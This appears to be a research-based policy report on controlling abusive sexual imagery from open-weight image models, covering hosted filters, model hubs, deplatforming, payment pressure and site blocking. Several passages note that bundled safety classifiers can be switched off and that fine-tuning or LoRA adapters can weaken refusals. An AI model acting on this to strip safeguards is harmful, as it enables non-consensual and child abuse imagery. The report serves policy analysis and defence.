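# Governing what open-weight AI models produce when hosted filters no longer apply

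## What hosted filters do and what is lost when a model can be downloaded

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. A hosted model stays on its company's computers, and users reach it only through the company's website, app or programming interface. Companies enforce most of their rules for image generators in the software around the model. A company that hosts a model can therefore screen requests, keep records, close accounts and report crimes, but a person who has the weights can run the model without those checks. Governing open-weight models means finding out who can still act against misuse once those checks are gone, and how much their actions achieve.

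Most of the evidence concerns two overlapping kinds of sexual material. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also counts threats to make or share such images, and notes that AI-generated NCII disproportionately depicts women and girls. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means imagery of the sexual abuse of anyone under 18, whether a camera or a model produced it. An intimate image of a child is both NCII and CSAM.

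The checks on hosted models grew out of private content moderation, in which a company writes and enforces its own rules about what people may post or make on its service, without waiting for a court. Large platforms automated much of this work before image generators became popular. Hosted image services use both kinds of automated tool that *Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, describes: hash matching, which looks for copies of known material, and predictive tools, which judge new material.

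### A forbidden request on a hosted service

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published enough about its services to show what happens when a user uploads an ordinary photograph of a schoolmate under 18 and asks for a sexual image of that person.

The request arrives under an account, which doesn't stop anyone by itself but ties the upload to someone the company can later ban or report. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers who build on its models, recommends a stable identifier for every end user for the same reason.

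According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), classifiers, which are programs trained to sort allowed from forbidden material, next screen the prompt before it reaches the image model. They work best on requests that state openly what the user wants. A separate monitor then examines the text and any uploaded picture, and can stop the process before the model generates an image.

Uploads also go through hash matching. Software reduces a picture to a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known CSAM. The hashes are perceptual, meaning that similar pictures give similar fingerprints, so the software can still find a match after someone has resized or compressed the file. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), an American digital-rights group, explains that matching tools compare content with existing content. A newly generated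 image is not on any list, and neither is the schoolmate's photograph, which is innocent until someone alters it. For new material a service needs a classifier, which estimates what a picture shows and can both miss abusive images and flag innocent ones. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American hotline for reporting CSAM, now offers companies hashes of generated CSAM. This helps a service block further copies of an image that someone has already found and assessed, but a generator can always produce a different one.

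If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it or produce something harmless instead, because developers train this behavior into its weights. If the model complies, the monitor inspects the finished image before the user sees it and can catch harmful content that the wording of the request didn't reveal.

OpenAI tested these layers with 3,112 prompts written to provoke forbidden images of many kinds. In the product's faster mode, an automated grader flagged 685 of the resulting images as breaking the rules. The prompt check would have caught 529 of them (77.2%) and the image check 598 (87.3%). Together they would have caught 658 (96.1%), leaving 27 to reach the user. In the slower "thinking" mode, the model produced forbidden images much less often, in 464 of 6,944 attempts, but the filters caught only 87.5% of those. OpenAI also reports about 99% safe outputs for both modes,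 but that figure includes all the images that never broke a rule. None of these numbers isolates CSAM, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) notes that American law forbids stress-testing a model with such material, even if it is simulated.

The remaining stages deal with the user. A service that keeps a log can connect one blocked request with twenty others from the same account, which no check on a single prompt can do. At OpenAI, human experts look at a case only after a classifier has flagged it. They are needed because classifiers can be wrong, as most flags were in the early use of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that a small group of invited users had made over 3 million images, and that automated systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers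 confirmed about 30% of the flags and closed the accounts. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, there would have been fewer than 450 confirmed violations, and false alarms would have outnumbered them by more than two to one.

OpenAI bans users once a violation is confirmed, but some open new accounts, which the company's investigators try to find. If the violation involves CSAM, even just a request for it, OpenAI also reports the user to NCMEC. OpenAI says these reports may identify the user and the victim and include the content, and that NCMEC passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. One user can be the subject of several reports, so this is not a count of offenders. It covers uploads as well as attempts to generate images.

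Hosting lets a company intervene in these ways, but only if it is willing to. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Grok, the hosted model of Elon Musk's company xAI, which people used in late December 2025 to make non-consensual images, at a peak rate of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

### The same request on a downloaded model

Now suppose the user has an open-weight image model on a home computer and makes the same request there.

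| Control | What remains on a downloaded model |
|---|---|
| Account and ban | Nothing at the point of use |
| Prompt and upload checks | Nothing, unless the user chooses to install them |
| Refusals trained into the model | Present at first; further training can weaken them |
| Output check | Only a bundled filter, which the user can switch off |
| Log and human review | Nothing |
| Report to a hotline | Nothing, unless someone later finds the image |
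| Later repairs by the developer | Nothing for copies already downloaded |
| Removal of sexual images from the training data | Still effective; further training can restore the ability |
| Licence terms | Still binding, but the developer cannot see a breach |

The controls that remain after a model is downloaded are mainly those the developer applied before release. The most fundamental is the choice of training data, because a model trained on few sexual images is poor at making them. OpenAI reported that, before training DALL-E 2, it used classifiers to find and remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Its researchers tested the method by training two versions of an earlier model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it. They set the filter to remove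 too much rather than too little because a developer can teach a model something new later but has great difficulty removing what it has already learned.

The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of what it removed was harmless. It also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man", which skewed the model's output until the researchers reweighted the data. The argument about forgetting also works against the developer once the weights are public, because anyone can then teach the model what was filtered out. Kamachee and colleagues accept this but still recommend data filtering, because it forces a would-be abuser to add an ability the model would otherwise already have.

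They also recommend that developers test how a model behaves after harmful further training before they release it, since developers learn little about what people will do with an altered model by asking the unaltered one for forbidden images. A developer can also open access in steps, for example by first offering the model as a service and watching how people misuse it. Both measures have to come before publication, because the developer can release a safer version afterwards but cannot recall the old one.

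A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it becomes the host and can apply every check described above. But the original developer no longer controls how the model is used, so each new host decides for itself whether to apply those checks.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.0

Two releases a few months apart in 2022 made this distinction matter in practice. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 in the spring to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, but did not release the weights. It asked early users not to share realistic images of faces. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page explains that the company filtered the training data, screened prompts and uploads, and monitored use with both software and staff. It widened access in stages, and by September more than 1.5 million people were creating over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available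 without waitlist* (2022).

Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described a file of a few gigabytes that needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good home computer could provide. The company released the model with a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and a safety classifier that was switched on by default. It said users could "readily" adjust the classifier's settings. Kamachee and colleagues judge that neither safeguard was a substantial barrier, because users could trivially disable the classifier and nobody could effectively enforce the licence terms.

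Stable Diffusion's licence belongs to a family called OpenRAIL, which lets anyone use and pass on a model provided that a list of forbidden uses travels with it. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post introducing a sister licence, leaves enforcement to whoever releases the model. It argues that the restrictions deter some misuse because enforcement is always possible, but concedes that for openly released models the restrictions alone "might not be enough". A licensor has to learn of a breach before acting on it, and a model running offline sends back no information. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* also warns that the training set contained adult material and that the model was unfit for use in products "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations".

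Researchers got some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Altered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x, by contrast, became effective tools for making such images. The early targets were mostly celebrities, but within months add-on software had extended the risk to anyone with a few photographs online.

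The comparison does not isolate the effect of hosting, because the two models were also trained on different data. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which had open weights but filtered training data, later attracted far less use of this kind, so part of the gap between the 2022 releases probably comes from the data. Also, only OpenAI could see what DALL-E 2's users attempted, so outsiders' failure to find abuse there is weaker evidence than a search of public model collections would be. The history still supports the narrower conclusion that a licence and a removable filter did not prevent large-scale misuse of a model trained with sexual images.

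### From the developer to the site where images are shared

Much of that misuse involved derivatives, which are altered versions of the original release. The general model that others adapt is called the base model. One way to make a derivative is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter achieves a similar effect with less computation. The base model's weights stay the same, and the extra training produces a small add-on file that changes the output when a user loads the two together. One person may keep a single base model and dozens of adapters, each for a particular style, object or face.

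Most adapters have nothing to do with abuse, but their small size makes the harmful ones hard to remove. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the British hotline for CSAM, explains that people can share these files privately and use them offline, without returning to the site that first hosted them. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 models for making CSAM, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified victims.

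Kamachee and colleagues describe the route from release to use as a supply chain and roughly estimate the number of actors at each stage. Tens of developers train capable base models. Tens of model hubs, where users upload and download models, distribute them. Thousands of modifiers make derivatives and upload them again, so one model may pass through a hub many times. Hundreds of applications, including nudification tools that turn a photo of a clothed person into a sexual image, offer derivatives through a simple web page or app. Millions of users are at the end of the chain, and some of them skip the applications and run a model at home. The images then move to social media, private chats and dedicated websites. Ding and colleagues note that activists and researchers have identified hundreds of these websites.

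Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hubs bottlenecks because they are the narrow points of this chain. A rule for a few dozen organisations is easier to monitor than one for millions of individuals. Besides storing files, some hubs let users train models on their service, and they can screen that training. Civitai, a hub for image and video models, reported that users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters of all kinds with its tools in 2024. Hubs also face a harder judgement than sites that host pictures. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) observe that a model can contain unlawful content and is also a tool with many uses, so a moderator has to consider what strangers will do with the file.

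Ding and colleagues add services that never handle a model. Their map has 11 categories of technology, including search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and payment processors, which help people find abusive tools or help sellers earn money from them. Pressure on these services can hurt a business built on an open-weight model even when nobody can take back the weights. It does little to stop someone who already has the file and doesn't want customers or an audience.

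The evidence on how well these controls work comes from several kinds of sources, each of which misses something different. Studies of banned forums, payment cut-offs and blocked sites measured real changes in behaviour, but only among people who depended on a website. Counts of models on hubs and records of removals cover public uploads but not private copies. A live test of a hosted tool shows only what it refused that day. Hotlines count only what reaches them, and forum studies and surveys cover only people willing to post or answer. The results of experiments on safeguards depend on how hard the experimenters tried to break them, and a new statute is weak evidence until someone enforces it. No single method traces a model from its release to the harm, so the case for any control has to draw on several.

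## What studies of banned communities and closed sites found

Companies have banned many communities from their services (deplatforming), and some of these bans left enough public data for researchers to compare behaviour before and after. Most of the studies concern hate speech and harassment, not sexual images, but they are still the most careful measurements of displacement, in which banned users or material move elsewhere instead of disappearing.

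After a community or site is removed, researchers can measure how many people stay active, how much each of them posts, and how extreme the posts become. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, if a forum loses its less active members, the average number of posts per person rises even if nobody posts more.

### Bans within Reddit

Reddit is made up of topic forums, called subreddits, which volunteers run and the company can close. In the summer of 2015 it closed several for harassment, including a forum for mocking overweight people, with over 150,000 subscribers, and a racist forum with over 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) matched about 25,000 people who had posted in these two forums with users who had not. The matched users frequented related forums and had accounts of similar age, reputation and posting volume.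 The comparison was needed because a moderators' protest that July reduced activity across Reddit.

About 21% of the fat-shaming forum's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. The ban had no detectable effect on how much the remaining users posted, but it did affect their language. The researchers had compiled lists of hateful words typical of the two forums, and the gap in the use of these words between the banned forums' users and their matches shrank by 91% and 81%. There was no significant rise in hateful language in the other forums that took in these users. Copycat forums appeared at once, but within weeks they had died out or Reddit had closed them.

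The drop of 80% or more probably overstates how much people changed their habits, because the count before the ban included posts in the two forums, where the hateful language was concentrated. Closing the forums would have lowered the count even if their members had kept writing as before everywhere else.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) raise this objection in *Can hate speech be banned online?* and avoid the problem in their own study of a larger ban. In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 forums at once but let their members stay. Di Lizia and Shevchenko identified the 112 largest and compared about 189,000 users of those forums with everyone else on Reddit, counting only comments made outside the banned forums. After the ban, these users' comments contained about 20% fewer slurs, even relative to other people's comments in the same discussions. The banned forums' most committed members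 also left 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit. Right-wing users largely account for the fall in slurs, and left-wing users for the extra comments.

Neither study could follow users closely after they left Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 of the fat-shaming forum's usernames on Voat, a rival site where users continued the same abuse in a successor forum. That is about 7% of the original forum's users in their data, and others may have moved under new names. The researchers concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit but had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

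### Communities that moved to their own sites

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues followed two communities after they left Reddit. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which moved in February 2020 after Reddit stopped most members from posting. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women and society for their lack of sexual partners, which Reddit banned in November 2017. Each forum's leaders set up a replacement website and encouraged members to join.

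The researchers collected posts for 120 days before and after each move and fitted a trend line to each period, leaving out the 15 days on either side of the move to avoid the initial rush. The table gives each line's value on the day of the move.

| Daily measure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting | From about 7,600 to 2,800 | From about 960 to 180 |
| Posts | From about 26,700 to 12,200 | From about 4,800 to 2,200 |
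| Newcomers | From about 215 to 137 | From about 225 to 10 |
| Posts per person | Up by 1.1 | Up by 7.4 |

Posts per person rose because the less committed members stayed behind, not because the ban energised those who moved. The researchers compared the activity of people who used the same name on both sites. These users had been far more active on Reddit than the average member. After the move, the 8,651 from r/The_Donald typically posted 43% less, and the 286 from r/Incels 31% less. The heaviest posters cut their output to about a quarter of its earlier level, although some of that fall was likely anyway, since people selected for an unusually busy four months tend to be less busy in the next four.

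The results on extremity differ between the two communities. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used software to score how rude or hostile posts were when they mentioned each group's favourite targets, such as Democrats or feminism. For r/The_Donald, the share of these posts that counted as toxic rose by about 42% just after the move. It also rose among people who had used the same name on both sites, so the departure of milder members does not explain all of the change. For r/Incels there was no significant change. Daily posts on r/The_Donald had fallen by more than half, so the total number of toxic posts probably fell at first. The researchers had no data on what members did to other people, so they could not tell whether a smaller but more hostile community does less harm.

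Both communities had started on a platform that could lock them out. Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harassed trans people, feminists, autistic people and others, already controlled its own data and could restore it from backups. In August 2022 a Canadian trans activist its members had targeted began pressing technology companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which had protected it against attacks that flood a site with traffic, stopped serving it on 3 September, and a Russian competitor did the same two days later. Some of the largest networks that carry internet traffic then blocked routes to the forum. It went completely offline for about a week in September and another in October, but its operator kept finding other hosts and eventually used a hosting company of his own.

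*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) draws on the forum's public posts since 2013, more than 10 million in all. By the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits had each fallen by about half. Before the disruption, 9% of members had written 80% of the posts. About half of this core came back, compared with 13% of the casual members. Those who returned posted almost as often as before, so most of the decline came from people leaving.

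The publicity also brought in about 1,500 new members. Their posts were much more toxic than those of existing members for the first few weeks, then settled to a similar level.

During the outages, members moved to the forum's public groups on the messaging app Telegram. At times the forum and these groups together carried more messages than the forum had before the disruption. Members returned quickly whenever the forum reopened, and its main rival gained no significant activity. The study has no matched comparison group, but a general slump in such forums is unlikely to explain the fall, because the rival's numbers held steady.

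It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Vu and colleagues report that the forum recovered quickly from later attacks, at one point returning to its level of activity before the interruption, and then moved mainly to the dark web in mid-2023. They also note that the campaign on Twitter peaked at nearly 900 posts in a day and had almost died out within about a month, while the operator kept repairing the site. They think even a series of court orders against service providers is unlikely to be very effective unless the authorities can also stop or deter the people who maintain the forum.

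### Two closures of deepfake communities

Reddit's forum for deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body, attracted wide attention in December 2017 because its members were making pornography of people who had not consented. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018. A dedicated site, which had its own discussion forum, opened eight days later and became the best-known place to publish such videos.

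*Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) found that the new site's forum averaged 725 posts a month from the beginning of 2020 to August 2021, about 9.5% of the Reddit forum's peak in January 2018. This comparison is a poor guide to the amount of abuse, because it compares an established forum with a single month when the technology was new and in the news, and because it leaves out the videos, which were the new site's main business. In the section of the forum where people commissioned deepfakes, 98.5% of the demand was for non-consensual pornography.

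The ban also helped to concentrate the community. Many members told each other that they had nowhere else to learn or practise making deepfakes, and video tutorials indirectly sent newcomers to the site. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, later described the site to CBS News as the "central node" of this kind of abuse. Relying on one site also left the community exposed if it failed, which it did in May 2025. According to a homepage notice quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn, and the site had lost data and would not return.

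A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing NCII a US federal crime and requires platforms to remove it on request. Nobody has established that the law led the provider to withdraw, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as a single event and looked for its effects on other sites. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on two large pornographic sites, labelled A and B, and on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask for sexual material.

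The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the event. For each section devoted to synthetic sexual images, they built a weighted combination of other pornographic sections of the same site that closely matched its activity before the event. Any later gap between the two was the estimated effect. They then repeated the procedure for each of the other sections, as if the event had affected it, to see whether gaps of that size also appeared where no effect was expected.

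On site A, the deepfake section averaged 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than its synthetic control. Posts labelled as AI-generated on site B rose by 103 a week, but its sections for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. The 4chan board gained about 3,300 posts a week. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the board and classed 86% as requests for synthetic sexual images of someone. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

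These figures are good evidence that activity on the three sites did not fall, but much weaker evidence that the closure drove people there. On site A the increase began in mid-March, before both the vote and the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British one, whose first compliance deadline fell that month. The 4chan board had been offline for 11 days in late April, so its rise began as a recovery from that outage. The statistical test for the board also had only nine other sections for comparison, too few to reach the usual threshold of significance. Image generators were also improving throughout the period, which would have increased the number of AI images on these sites but not the older kinds of pornography used as the control.

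The increase also seems too large to be explained by displacement alone. Over seven years the closed site had accumulated about 49,000 forum posts, or roughly 130 a week. Its final months may have been busier, but site A alone gained more than five times that average. Even if every member of the closed site had moved there and kept posting at the same pace, most of the increase would have come from other people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe net growth as well as displacement. They counted only people who posted, so their figures leave out people who only viewed.

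Some former members may have gone to places the study could not observe. Ding and colleagues describe deepfake communities of up to 100,000 members that have moved between at least seven platforms, most recently to Telegram groups where people used Grok to make intimate images. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose r/The_Donald and r/Incels partly because both moved to public websites, since a community scattered across private channels would have been harder to study, both technically and ethically. This choice limits what the research can find, because a researcher cannot tell whether members who disappear from public view have given up or joined a private group.

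Services on messaging apps are also built to survive the loss of an account. CIR's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* describes automated accounts that sell sexual deepfakes while their operators keep the audience, the payments and the image-making computers elsewhere. Removing such an account therefore removes only a point of sale, which the operator can replace. Similarly, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counts the closure of the site in 2025 as progress against the spread of these images, but judges that making them was as easy as ever.

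### Social network software that anyone can run

In all of these cases, someone could withdraw a service that the community needed, even if only for a while. Mastodon is closer to the problem of open weights because its developers publish the software. Anyone can download it, alter it and run a social network on their own server. These servers can exchange posts with one another and with servers running compatible programs, forming a network called the Fediverse. Each server's operator decides what to allow and which other servers to connect to.

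In July 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, replaced its own software with an altered version of Mastodon's. Mastodon's developers objected, but they had released the code under a free licence and could not take it back. Many operators of other servers in the network blocked Gab, so posts no longer passed between their servers and Gab's. Apple and Google had kept Gab's own app out of their stores, but its members could use phone apps compatible with Mastodon until the makers of several of them blocked Gab too. These decisions cut Gab off from much of the network, but it could still run the software for its own members. Isolation makes a social network less useful because people join one to reach others, whereas a person running an image model at home needs no connection to anyone.

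Extremist groups have used such software on other occasions. In We Distribute's *Digesting the “Child Safety on Federated Social Media” Report*, a longtime participant in the Fediverse recalls the Islamic State using servers that ran Diaspora, an earlier program of this kind. The forum Kiwi Farms also had a server running Pleroma, which is compatible with Mastodon. Vu and colleagues found that visitors moved to this server in September 2022, when the forum lost another of its web addresses, but most left for a different address within days.

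A network of independent servers also has no central team to look for illegal material. *Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, by Thiel and DiResta (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined what this means for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers looked at public posts on 25 of the largest Mastodon servers they could access, according to Silicon Republic's *Mastodon is full of child abuse material, study claims* (2023). In two days they found 112 matches with known CSAM and nearly 2,000 posts carrying hashtags associated with it. Volunteers do most of the moderation and have few technical tools for detecting such images, according to the Observatory's summary, *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media*.

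Thiel said the two days had produced more matches than his group had probably seen in all its earlier analyses of social media, according to Engadget's *Mastodon's decentralized social network has a major CSAM problem*. This doesn't show that CSAM makes up a larger share of posts on Mastodon than on centralised platforms, because the earlier projects looked at different material for different purposes. Large platforms may also look cleaner because they remove known images before outside researchers can see them, a check that many volunteer operators lacked.

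The count could also be much too low. Hash matching misses most newly generated images, and the researchers sampled only public posts on large servers, not private messages or small invite-only servers.

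## What studies of payments, search results and site blocking found

A website that can move from host to host still needs other companies to process its payments, list it in search results and carry its traffic. Each of these services is a chokepoint if many sellers or users depend on it and few firms provide it. Pressure on a chokepoint works by cutting off a seller's income or by creating friction, meaning added cost, effort or risk that deters some users without making the act impossible. It does not remove the material itself. Researchers have measured both effects in older online markets for counterfeit goods and pirated films and books.

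### The banks behind email spam

Most people who sent spam in 2010 were advertisers working on commission. A separate business, called an affiliate program, ran the online shop, took the payment and arranged delivery, and typically gave the spammer 30–50% of each sale. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied which part of this trade would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and identified 45 programs and shop brands selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

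The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. The cards' issuer gave them the transaction records, which showed the bank that handled each seller's payments. The 76 authorised purchases went through only 13 banks, and three of these served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam for such goods. That share is weighted by how much spam advertised each shop, not by the shop's sales, and it assumes that all of a program's sites used the same bank as the ones the researchers tested.

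A good target has to be hard to replace as well as concentrated. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses, but a seller who lost an address could buy another for under a dollar. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange and came with set-up fees. When the researchers continued buying for another four months, they found that many programs had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new to them.

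This showed where pressure might work, and action by brand owners and card networks soon tested whether it would. A brand owner would buy something from a suspect site and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and could fine the bank for keeping the client. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 programs for about two years, made 429 successful purchases and obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

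The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a program after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

A complaint usually made a seller lose its bank, but only slightly raised the chance that the seller would stop trading. Even the last row may overstate closures, because some sellers had learned to spot test buyers and refuse their orders. Changing banks was still expensive. Payment companies commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could also lose that money, which in many cases was more than $1 million.

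Software sellers fared worse than drug sellers. For 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, no later purchase succeeded, compared with 4 of the 32 accounts for medicines. These are small numbers, but the sellers' own messages support them. In late 2011 a major software manufacturer complained about all the programs selling pirated software and pursued each new account they opened. One program told its partners that it was closing until it found another way to take payments, and a member of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all such programs had closed. But at least two survived by removing that manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse.

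Drug sellers faced less thorough pressure and found ways around it. In 2010 nearly 90% of their card transactions carried the correct code for medicines. After Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk in 2011, about half carried a false code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries. Some sellers demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, which also drove away real customers. One advertiser said only about 10% of its orders were now going through.

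Some programs tried other forms of payment, including Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues report that software sellers had no success with them. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found a similar result for a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. The service turned to Bitcoin after researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. The study's data end in July 2016, and customers may be more willing to pay in cryptocurrency now.

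### Blocking one pirate site or many

Film piracy is closer to the problem of open weights, because anyone who has a copy can make more. British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had about 98% of the market, to block certain websites that offered pirated films. The films stayed online, and users could still reach them through other sites or through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

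*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three rounds of these orders. The first, in 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site in Britain. The second covered 19 sites in 2013, and the third covered 53 in 2014. The data were a market-research company's records of the websites its panel members visited, including 24,620 people for the third round. The blocks applied to nearly everyone, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers tested whether people who had used the blocked sites heavily changed their behaviour more than people who had used them little.

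After the order to block the Pirate Bay, the site's heaviest users cut their visits from about 231 a month to 12. But their visits to other torrent sites, which help people share files directly, rose from about 80 a month to 103. VPN use also increased, and there was no lasting rise in the use of legal services.

The larger rounds, in 2013 and 2014, by contrast increased legal viewing. In 2014, visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%, and the people affected used paid streaming services 7–12% more than they otherwise would have. They also made fewer visits to pirate sites that remained open, but this decline had begun before the blocks, so the researchers made no claim about its size. The 2013 round reduced visits to sites that store pirated files, but not to torrent sites.

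Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a replacement. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but losing 20 may mean having to search for an unfamiliar one and risk downloading malicious software. That explanation is plausible, but people also had better-established legal services to turn to in 2013 and 2014, since Netflix had launched in Britain only a few months before the first order.

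A later working paper found similar effects in India and Brazil, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. Visits to legal services rose by 8.1% after India blocked 380 sites in 2019, by 3.1% after it blocked another 173 in 2020, and by 5.2% after Brazil blocked 174 in 2021. In Brazil, visits to other pirate sites also rose.

The British study followed people for only about three months after each round, and the newer studies were also short. TorrentFreak mentions German and Italian research that found the effects of action against pirate sites soon faded. The film industry also has a stake in the results. In an earlier version of the British paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed that their research centre received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association, which campaigns for site blocking, but said the association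 had no control over the work.

Deleting stored files may be more effective than blocking access to them. When the American government shut down Megaupload, a large site that hosted pirated films, links to those films on many other sites stopped working. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a study by Danaher and Smith, found that the shutdown raised three film studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5%. Megaupload held more than 25 petabytes of data, which would have been hard to replace, but a model file of a few gigabytes is much easier to upload again.

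### Removing pirated works from search results

Kamachee and colleagues use the piracy studies to answer what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that a careful company achieves nothing once another has released a capable model without safeguards. They reply that obstacles reduce misuse even when determined people can get around them. As evidence, they write that removing links to pirated content from search results raises legal sales by 11–14%.

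Their source is a policy memo Smith wrote for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The memo supports a narrower claim. The only percentage it gives for removing links is "more than 14 percent", which applies only to e-books.

The 14% figure comes from Reimers (2016), *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*, which examined sales of books whose publishers had paid a company to find and remove pirated copies. TorrentFreak (2014) reported an earlier estimate of 15.4% from the same research, with no significant effect on other formats. According to Danaher and colleagues, the protection removed copies from websites as well as links from search engines, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of search. A 14% rise in sales doesn't mean that piracy fell by 14%.

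An experiment by Sivan, Smith and Telang provides better evidence on search itself. They removed links to pirated films from the first page of search results. Some people who would otherwise have watched a pirated copy paid for a legal one, although the pirate links were still available on later pages. The memo describes the experiment but doesn't give a percentage.

Reimers found that most of the additional book sales came from preventing casual copying rather than professional piracy. This fits with Kamachee and colleagues' argument that friction could be especially useful against AI-generated NCII because many of its makers are teenagers. But the piracy studies mainly measured how many people switched to a legal product. Someone who can't find a pirated film can subscribe to Netflix, but there is no lawful substitute for a sexual image of a classmate. Someone who is blocked from making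 one might give up or search harder, and sales data can't show which is more likely.

### Visa, Mastercard and Pornhub

In December 2020, card companies put pressure on Pornhub, a free pornography site that made money from advertising and paid subscriptions and let anyone upload videos. On 4 December, *The New York Times* published Nicholas Kristof's column *The Children of Pornhub*, which described videos of rape and child abuse on the site and questioned why card companies did business with it. Visa and Mastercard began investigations. On 8 December, Pornhub limited uploads to users whose identity it had verified.

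On 10 December Mastercard announced that it had confirmed that Pornhub hosted unlawful material and had ended the use of its cards on the site. Visa suspended payments while it continued to investigate. On 14 December Pornhub suspended all existing videos from unverified uploaders. The technology site Motherboard reported that the number of videos fell from about 13.5 million to fewer than 5 million.

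The timing suggests that the card companies had considerable influence, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the publicity, which had already led Pornhub to restrict uploads. In July 2022 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss an abuse victim's claim against Visa, partly because Visa's earlier suspension of payments had made Pornhub's owner change how it operated. Visa then also suspended payments to the owner's advertising business.

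The number of suspended videos is a poor measure of how much abuse ended. Pornhub selected videos by the status of the uploader, so it suspended lawful videos along with abusive ones. Verifying an uploader also doesn't establish that everyone in a video consented, and the suspensions couldn't remove copies that people had already saved or posted elsewhere. The clearest effect was that a very large public site stopped distributing millions of videos whose origin it couldn't establish. The site survived, helped by advertising income that didn't depend on viewers' card payments.

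### Decisions without a court

Performers who lawfully sold their own videos through Pornhub lost card payments too. Many sex workers and civil-liberties groups object that a payment company can cut off a lawful business without a hearing, published evidence or an independent appeal. Payment pressure is effective because there are few card networks, but that also leaves a business that has done nothing wrong with few alternatives.

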